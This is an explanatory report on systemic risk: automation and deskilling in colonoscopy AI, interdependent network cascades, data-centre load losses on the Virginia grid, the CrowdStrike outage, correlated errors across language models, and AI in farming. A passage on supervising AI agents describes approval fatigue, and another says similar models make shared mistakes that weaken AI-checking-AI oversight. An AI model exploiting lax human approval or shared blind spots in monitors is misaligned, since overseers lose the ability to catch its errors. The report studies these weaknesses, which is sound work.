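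Hollnagel has a good point when he criticises investigators who study only accidents, and Perrow made the same complaint. But studying only successes weakened the research on high reliability organisations. Investigators need to study both accidents and successes, preferably in the same kind of work.

Apollo 13 gives some support to improvisation, backup resources and better design as ways of coping with unplanned events. People found a way to use the lunar module as a lifeboat, which its landing mission didn't require, but this worked only because the module had its own oxygen and batteries. If the designers had made all the carbon dioxide filter canisters the same shape, the crew wouldn't have needed to build an adapter with tape.

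### What automation leaves to people

Leveson notes that many designs rely on operators to notice and correct what the machinery gets wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that automation makes this harder because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring an automated process, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come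 in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Monitoring an automatic system is hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the rancher's reseeding hid the pasture's decline. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

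Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift, or practise on simulators, and that machines be designed to fail obviously. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

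Some pilot skills fade more than others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 simulator study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

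### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. Once it was introduced, the centres switched it on or off at random by date. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

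The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought it more likely that their habits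 had changed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors who were using it with doctors whom it had already made worse. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients would also explain why the rates were low both with and without AI.

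Later studies have not repeated the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
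| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, though not by a wide margin. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the loss there might be real but temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter in an outage, because people would still be used to AI help when it began.

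Okumura and colleagues studied conditions closer to an outage at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. They report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline over three years, though ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a small loss. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

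AI also has benefits to weigh against any loss of skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors received the devices and fell slightly elsewhere. If AI adds 4.2 points when it is on and lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, the full drop seen in Poland, it would have to be off for about 41% of examinations before patients were worse off on average. This is a rough estimate using figures from two countries, but it suggests that lost skill is a weak reason to keep AI out of colonoscopy. The average matters less for an aircraft or a power grid, which can be lost if an operator takes over badly just once.

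It is still unclear whether Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is justified. Calafiore describes an editorial warning that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until somebody removes the AI. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study included only six doctors.

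### Supervising AI agents

A doctor using polyp detection still holds the camera, but someone supervising an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, may do little except approve requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this work weakens the abilities it requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. In one study they review, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that AI developers may use people's approvals to train later models, so careless approvals could also make the agents worse.

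In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating supervisors, and regular practice of the underlying skill. They explain why these measures might work but do not test them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts scenarios of how AI agents could cause harm at work. In 1,420 of them, or 17%, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The scenarios are imagined, so these figures don't measure how often people actually stop checking.

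### Can anyone measure resilience?

An organisation can measure parts of its ability to survive surprises. A hospital can count its free beds and the staff it could call in, and time how long they take to arrive. Woods proposes the risk of saturation as the general quantity to track, but says that a system's limits are uncertain and keep moving, and that the people responsible tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. Apollo 13's controllers could calculate how long the water would last once they knew what had happened, but nobody could have given the mission a single score for its ability to survive surprises before the launch.

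The evidence that building resilience reduces accidents is also limited. Woods writes that the key evidence comes from case studies in which people either extended a system's capacity in time or had lost or exhausted it. Such cases, especially Apollo 13, make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how many accidents an organisation would avoid by paying for more slack, or how often improvisation makes things worse. Researchers could learn more by giving extra staff or training to a random selection of similar hospitals and comparing harm to patients there with harm at the rest over several years.

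People's ability to work without AI is easier to test. The Polish centres' random schedule measured this ability regularly, although its purpose was to evaluate the AI. Other hospitals could switch their AI off on random days and track how often staff find growths, though they would probably miss a few more on those days.

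## How does a failure in one network bring down others?

Failures reach several networks in two ways. In a *cascade*, the failure spreads because one part depends on another, as when a telephone exchange stops because the power station that supplies it has stopped. In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail together because they share a supplier, a component, data or a flaw. The two pumps on one clogged canal failed this way.

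Cascading failures and failures with a shared cause need different defences. A backup battery at a telephone exchange can stop a power cut from disabling the exchange, but it does not protect two exchanges from a fault in the software they both run.

### Two networks that need each other

Physicists study cascades with simple models in which a network is a set of *nodes*, such as power stations or servers, with links between them. In these models, a node works only if it belongs to the main cluster, the one large group of nodes still connected to one another.

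Suppose the links are random, with an average of *k* per node, and damage leaves a random share *p* of the nodes. Let *P* be the share of the original nodes that still work. A node works if it survives the damage, which has probability *p*, and at least one of its links leads to another working node. It has *kP* such links on average, and the chance that it has none is exp(−*kP*). So

*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*)).

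This equation has a positive solution only when *p* > 1/*k*. With *k* = 4, the network shrinks gradually and disappears only when the damage removes 75% of the nodes.

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues coupled two such networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published the following year. Each node has a partner in the other network, and neither partner works without the other. A power station might need a server to control it, while the server needs the station's electricity. A pair now works only if it survives the damage and both partners connect to the main cluster of their own network. The term in brackets therefore appears twice:

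*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*))².

The table gives the share of nodes still working when *k* = 4.

| Nodes removed by the first damage | 0% | 20% | 35% | 38% | 39% | 70% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 98% | 76% | 59% | 55% | 54% | 9% | 0% |
| Coupled pair | 96% | 71% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Substituting *y* for *kP* and rearranging the equation gives *kp* = *y*/(1 − e^(−*y*))², which we can use to find the exact point of collapse. The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.455 at *y* = 1.256. With *k* = 4, *p* must therefore be at least 0.614, so the pair can lose up to 38.6% of its nodes. At that point 31% of the nodes still work, but slightly more damage causes them all to fail.

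The collapse takes many steps. Suppose the damage removes 39% of the nodes in network A. Some of the survivors lose their connection to the main cluster, which leaves 54% working. The failed nodes' partners in network B then fail, which breaks up B and leaves 45% of its nodes working. The next steps leave 41% in A and 39% in B. By the fifteenth step about 31% remain and each step removes only 0.4 percentage points, so an observer could reasonably think the cascade was dying out. Then the losses grow again, and by about the thirtieth step nothing works.

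A single network resists random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links, because random damage rarely hits those hubs. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that this uneven spread of links makes coupled networks more vulnerable, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

In these models, every node depends on a node in the other network. In *Interdependent Networks* (2010), Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin relaxed this assumption and found that the decline becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Giving a server its own generator, for example, reduces the number of nodes that depend on the grid.

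### What real grids add

A companion text, also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half of the system. In a real power grid, when a line disconnects, its current moves at once to the remaining lines, and the one that overloads may be far away. In these models, failure instead spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

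Suppose ten identical lines each carry 80% of their capacity. If two disconnect, the other eight run at 100%. If three disconnect, the other seven would have to carry 114%, so they disconnect too. If each line carried only 20%, the network could lose half its lines without overloading the rest, but a map of the links would look the same in both cases.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared three measures of how badly failures and attacks damage a power network. Two used only the pattern of links, and the third was the size of the resulting blackout. They concluded that relying on the pattern of links alone can be misleading.

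In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Hines later worked with Mert Korkali and others to model the physics of a power grid coupled to a communication network that helped control it. In all but the most extreme version, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable because the communication network allowed it to respond during a cascade. The simpler models leave out this benefit.

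Both results come from models that differ mainly in what they assume happens when a link breaks. If a power station shuts down whenever it loses contact with its server, the link spreads failure. If the station keeps running safely at its last setting, the link mostly brings benefits. An engineer can check what happens when each link in a real system breaks, which is more useful than asking whether coupling is good or bad in general.

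### Electricity and AI

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), points out that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, and the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications.

So far, AI and power grids are only partially coupled, because large data centres have batteries and generators, and grid operators can still do much of their work without AI. The coupling would be much closer to Buldyrev's model if a utility could not run its grid without an AI model that ran in a data centre dependent on the same grid. A generator at the data centre would break this loop if it had enough fuel to last until the grid recovered.

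In the incidents that grid authorities have recorded, data centres disconnected from the grid as a protective measure, although their power supply had not failed. The grid then had to absorb the sudden drop in demand.

### How 1,500 megawatts disappeared in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia, near Washington, D.C., has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed there and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes what happened next in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

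Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. It then tried to reconnect the line automatically, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so three attempts at each end of the line resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and voltage in the area dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

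Data centres have batteries that usually carry the computers through such dips, and the building returns to grid power almost immediately. But many of the data centres also counted the dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the building would switch to backup power until somebody reconnected it to the grid by hand. Bauer (2025) called this rule "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation for NERC.

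The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts of demand with it. In total, about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all from data centres, and most did not return for hours. The effect was like a large nuclear power station starting up without warning. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that was boosting it.

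The line protection, the reconnection attempts and the counters all worked as designed, and each was reasonable by itself. Grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a power station but had not expected so many customers to disconnect at once.

NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level in the Virginia event, but it was worried about what would happen as data centres grew. DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* makes the event sound closer to disaster than NERC does.

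### A larger repeat

A second event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of demand dropped off PJM's grid, nearly 4% of the system's total. The preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) trace the original fault to badly tightened bolts. A connection overheated, and a conductor on a power line pulled free. The protective equipment again cleared the fault correctly and tried to reconnect the line.

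This time the load disconnected in two waves. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power within half a minute of the fault. With less power flowing, voltage on the grid rose. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect.

The event therefore involved both mechanisms. The first wave was a common-cause failure, since many buildings with similar protection reacted to the same dips. The second was a cascade, because the data centres that had disconnected created the conditions that made others disconnect.

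PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Still, the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024. A larger loss is possible, because the two main clusters of data centres in Northern Virginia could draw about 6,400 megawatts if both peaked together.

The failure has not been shown to spread in the opposite direction. The data centres switched to their own power, and the official accounts do not mention any AI service failing as a result.

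### What the authorities now require

The head of PJM's operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said after the 2026 event that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Grid operators want data centres to *ride through* such disturbances, which means staying connected, or reconnecting almost at once, when a fault clears normally. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics were set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it adopted voluntary guidelines for them.

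For data centres, regulators have moved towards compulsory rules:

- In January 2025, NERC's review advised grid companies to model how large customers respond to faults. It left open whether such customers should have to register with NERC at all.
- In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a second review, of cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during ordinary faults.
- On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards, as Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reported. The deadline was 31 December.
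- In October the draft passed its final ballot. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that it would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.
- In November NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

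The first set of NERC standards will not solve the problem by itself. According to Wharton's presentation, it covers the conditions for connecting a data centre and the information grid planners need to model one. A minimum requirement for riding through disturbances should follow in 2027.

Texas has moved faster. In November, Cooper (2026) wrote in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the state's own ride-through standard were about to open. He argued that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction. Cooper runs an energy company, and his claim is still a prediction because those sites have yet to face a serious fault.

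Grid companies can also change how they program the reconnection attempts, and NERC advised them to consider data centres when they do. In 2024, longer gaps between the attempts could have kept the count below three in a minute. But longer gaps would also make customers on a line with a temporary fault wait longer for their power.

### One faulty file on 8.5 million machines

A common-cause failure can stop organisations that have no connection with one another. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to customers' Windows computers. The company's software watches for attacks and runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

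CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule that used 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. The mismatch did not show up in testing because earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the last piece, so the software never had to look at it. The update of 19 July did require the software to look at it, and the computer crashed when the software tried to read a value that was not there.

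CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines by then. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. The damage was large because big organisations that run important services were especially likely to have bought the software. The software was also a safety device, like the piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant in the Fermi 1 reactor. A spare computer would not have protected a hospital if the spare ran the same software and received the same update.

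CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, the same bug would have crashed far fewer machines. The company said it would release such updates in stages in future.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in the United States in November 2026 raised fears of a cyberattack. The table lists the causes the organisations stated, mostly taken from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

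| Began | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router that flooded the network with messages |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
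| 17 November | National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance |

None of these explanations involves AI, and Microsoft explicitly ruled out a role for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue* (2026). United and Marriott gave few details, but both said their problems were unrelated to cybersecurity. The stated causes differ enough that the cluster may be a coincidence. News organisations were also more likely to report a small fault once the FAA had grounded the country's flights.

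The FAA's failure was a cascade. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress. Technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, tried and failed to install a new router in October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line. Radar and communications became unreliable on both the primary and backup lines at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. This led to the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

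L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. This explanation and Bedford's could both be true, since the fault in the line could have exposed the incompatibility. The company had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control.

Microsoft's failure also required several conditions at once. According to Microsoft (2026), maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The servers should have handled all three together, but a hidden defect made them stop responding under the load. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which helps only while the remaining servers have spare capacity, as with the ten power lines. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

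The outage, which AI did not cause, also disrupted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. A company that planned to use Copilot as a backup for its other Microsoft tools would have lost both.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An organisation that depends on one AI supplier can add another to protect itself if one company's servers go down. Whether this also protects it against wrong answers depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

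*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

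For example, suppose a bank uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in about 10% of cases. The check misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent and equally likely to be any of three wrong answers, the check would miss errors in about 0.3% of cases. If instead, when one model was wrong, the other was also wrong half the time, and they then gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the check would miss errors in 3% of cases, about nine times as many.

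Models' mistakes may look similar partly because of errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Accurate models make few other errors, so such questions would form a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but this adjustment does not remove wrong official answers from a test.

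Both studies used models that are now old, and current models make fewer errors on most such tests. A bank could therefore have fewer shared errors in total, even if a larger proportion of the remaining errors were shared. It would need to measure this on its own cases, because similar answers on a general knowledge test do not show whether two models would miss the same fraud.

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same bad information, as the hundred schedulers did in the invented farming valley.

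### Dependencies that nobody has listed

Most organisations know their direct suppliers, but they may not know who supplies those suppliers. Two AI services with different names may use the same underlying model or run in the same data centre. A hospital that buys both in case one fails would have to ask about this, because it would not be in either contract.

Insurers have a particular reason to look for such links. An insurer can cover many customers because it expects only a few to claim at any one time, but the failure of a shared supplier can make thousands claim on the same day. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, in Switzerland, published a report on hidden shared dependencies.

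Almost every digital system uses cryptography. Banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same few algorithms to keep messages secret and confirm who sent them. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models.

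The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, so outsiders cannot yet work out which systems share the weaknesses.

Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, the users of these algorithms have been warned before any known harm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Any organisation that wants to follow them must first find everywhere it uses the older algorithms, including inside equipment it bought.

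## What happens to ecosystems when AI helps to manage them?

Farms, forests and fisheries have also begun to depend on shared software. On large mechanised farms, AI is usually added to existing equipment, for example by fitting a tractor with a camera and a program that distinguishes weeds from crops. Other programs turn soil readings into fertiliser plans, estimate how much carbon a forest stores, help to distribute water, or identify animals in photographs.

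The available measures of how widely people use these tools are indirect. They count companies and research papers, which shows a lot of interest, but not how many fields or fishing grounds people now manage with AI's help. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) counted 1,114 companies that were developing sensors, robots or AI analysis for farming, forestry and aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent sector, and China and the United States stood out for investment. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,504 research papers from 2020 to 2024 on AI and sustainability.

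### Four risks

Systemic risks come from interactions in a network rather than from any one part of it. In their 2021 article, Galaz and colleagues named four: biased advice, unequal access, cascading failure, and efficiency gained at the expense of resilience.

An AI system trained on data from a large industrial farm may give bad advice on a small farm with different soil and crops, or on the original farm once the climate there has changed. The clearest evidence that models transfer badly comes from recycling. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) quotes an expert whose team trained a waste-sorting model at one plant and found that it failed at another nearby. Fields probably differ from one another at least as much as recycling plants do.

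Farmers can also misuse a system that works. According to Galaz and colleagues, many used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, hoping for higher yields. The limit on nitrogen pollution is one of the planetary boundaries that people have already crossed.

Some places hardly appear in the research. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms*, a chapter of the 2025 report, maps the countries that appear in its collection of studies. Niger, whose population is growing unusually fast, and Tuvalu, which rising seas threaten, do not appear. This shows a gap in the research, but it does not show that the gap has caused harm, such as crop losses in Niger.

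By 2021, there was already some evidence of unequal access to AI. Early studies found that large farms gained most from AI, because they could spread the fixed costs over more land and save more on labour. Galaz and his co-authors also worried that companies selling seed and machinery would use farmers' data to charge them different prices or tie them to bad contracts.

The main example given of cascading failure was a ransomware attack in June 2021 that forced numerous meat plants in the United States to close. The attack showed that food production depends on connected computers. It was not a failure of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about what AI adds to the danger.

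The prediction that AI will make managed ecosystems more efficient but less resilient is still mostly untested. Industrial farming had already replaced varied landscapes with a few high-yielding crops, which leaves land more vulnerable to droughts and new pests. AI could speed this up, because automation is most profitable on large, uniform fields. But Galaz's team conceded that AI's effect would be hard to separate from the many other causes of land-use change. Four years later, Schön and colleagues still described large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI as unquantified.

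An invented example illustrates the trade-off. A farm can plant crop A, which yields 10 tonnes a hectare in a normal year and 2 in a drought, or crop B, which yields 7 and 6. Droughts come one year in ten, and the farm goes bankrupt if its yield falls below 4. A program that maximises the average yield will recommend planting only A, which averages 9.2 against 6.9 for B. The first drought bankrupts the farm. Planting half the land with each crop yields 8.5 in a normal year and 4 in a drought, so the farm survives, but its average yield is an eighth lower than with A alone.

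To correct this advice, the designers would have to change the objective. If they required the yield never to fall below 4, the same program would recommend planting half of each. Better data would not help, because A has the higher average unless droughts come in at least three years out of seven. A human adviser who cared only about the average would also recommend A, but one program can advise thousands of farms, which would then all fail in the same drought.

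### From private data to lost crops

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker wrote their report for the German Informatics Society, a professional association. They arrange the environmental risks of AI in three levels:

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Structural conditions | Concentrated power, weak governance, pressure for profit, technology that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Amplification mechanisms | Rebound effects, choices that are hard to reverse, new links between infrastructures, biased data, exaggerated faith in technology |
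| Impacts | Pollution and other material harm, lost knowledge, systems that recover less well from shocks |

Two experts helped apply the framework to farming and biodiversity. One runs a national data infrastructure for biodiversity, and the other works on food and water security.

The structural conditions here are mainly about who has the data. In Germany, private firms survey wildlife for environmental impact assessments and usually give the results only to their clients. Countries and fishing crews withhold catch data because the fish are valuable and the data could affect their quotas. Public records also have gaps. For example, volunteers report birds along roads and paths, so a map of their sightings partly reflects where people walk.

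An AI system trained on these records will have the same gaps, and amplification begins there. The food expert feared that most of the money and data would go to wealthy farmers, and that models would then overlook the indigenous crops that many small farmers grow. If those farmers came to rely on the models anyway, they might stop planting the crops and forget how to grow them. This impact would make them more dependent on the companies that supply the models. It would also give the companies more power, which is one of the structural conditions the process started from. Because of loops like this, Schön and colleagues doubt that more efficient algorithms or voluntary reporting would be enough.

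The farming case illustrates the framework but does not test it. The three researchers based the framework on a narrative review, choosing the literature by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol. They interviewed six people, two for each of three cases, and present the interviews as illustrations. The interview questions followed the framework, and the lead author sorted the answers into its categories, so the answers' fit with the framework is unsurprising.

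The biodiversity expert's testimony is stronger than the food expert's, because the biodiversity expert described existing gaps in data they work with, while the food expert mostly described what might happen. To test the later steps, researchers could record which crops small farmers plant before and after they start using an AI adviser, and compare any changes with those among similar farmers who don't use one.

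### When efficiency leads to more use

The food expert also feared that AI would encourage overproduction by making farming more efficient. This would be a *rebound effect*, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

Suppose a technology cuts the resources needed for each use by a share *s*, and the number of uses then grows by a share *r*. Total consumption becomes (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*) times what it was. If *s* is 20%, a 25% increase in use cancels the saving. If use grows by more than that, total consumption rises, which economists call *backfire*. In the invented valley, a scheduler that needed less water per hectare would not help the fish if the farmers used the saved water to irrigate more land.

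Something similar has happened with AI itself. Schön and colleagues cite a 2022 account from Meta, whose total electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses.

Autonomous cars are a good case for estimating the effect, since researchers have data on how people respond to cheaper or easier travel. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (Taiebat, Stolper and Xu, 2019) used a sample of 114,923 households from a 2017 US survey. When fuel cost 1% less per mile, people drove about 0.1% more. When the time cost of driving fell by 1%, they drove about 0.4% more. The time cost is the value of what people could otherwise be doing, and an autonomous car lowers it by letting them work or sleep on the way.

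If fuel economy improves by a share *X* and the cost of time falls by a share *Y*, these responses multiply travel by

(1 + *X*)^0.1 × (1 − *Y*)^(−0.4).

Dividing the result by 1 + *X* gives the change in fuel use. The table shows what happens when fuel economy improves by 20%.

| Fall in the cost of travel time | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distance travelled | +2% | +11% | +25% | +47% |
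| Change in fuel used | −15% | −7% | +4% | +22% |

Taiebat's team forecast that an average household would travel 2% to 47% more across the range of improvements they considered. They estimated that a 38% fall in the cost of time would add enough travel to cancel the 20% improvement in fuel economy. The rounded formula gives a figure closer to 34%. Richer households respond more strongly to the cost of time, so a 32% fall would be enough for them, while the poorest would need a 50% fall.

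These figures cover only people who already drive. They leave out trips by new users, such as children and people with disabilities, and trips cars make empty. Taiebat and colleagues also had to estimate the value of people's time from their income. In a small 2018 experiment they cite, researchers gave households a chauffeur as a stand-in for an autonomous car. Travel rose by 83% in the central estimate, but the results ranged from 4% to 341%.

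### How the boundary changes the answer

*Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* (Onat, Mandouri and colleagues, 2023) compared electric cars with and without autonomy in Qatar. It averaged across twelve car models and counted emissions from manufacturing and recycling as well as use. The drop in emissions from operating the car is 21% in the paper's summary but 17% in its detailed results.

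They also added 3.9 tonnes to the emissions from manufacturing to account for extra travel, because an owner who drives more each year wears the car out and replaces it sooner. Subtracting the 3.9 tonnes from their total gives the middle row of this table, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| What the comparison includes | Ordinary electric car | Autonomous electric car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
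| Operation only | 22.2 | 18.5 | −17% |
| Operation, manufacturing and recycling | 31.4 | 29.9 | −5% |
| All of these, plus earlier replacement | 31.4 | 33.8 | +8% |

The same car can look better or worse for the climate depending on which effects the analyst counts. Comparing only the electricity that two cars use is valid, but it cannot show whether autonomy will reduce emissions overall.

The first two rows and the last row of the table assume that the cars charge from a gas-fired power station. With solar power, both kinds of car emit much less, but the autonomous car's total is 45% higher than the ordinary car's, at 19.0 tonnes against 13.1. Efficient driving avoids few emissions when the electricity is clean, while the emissions from making the car remain.

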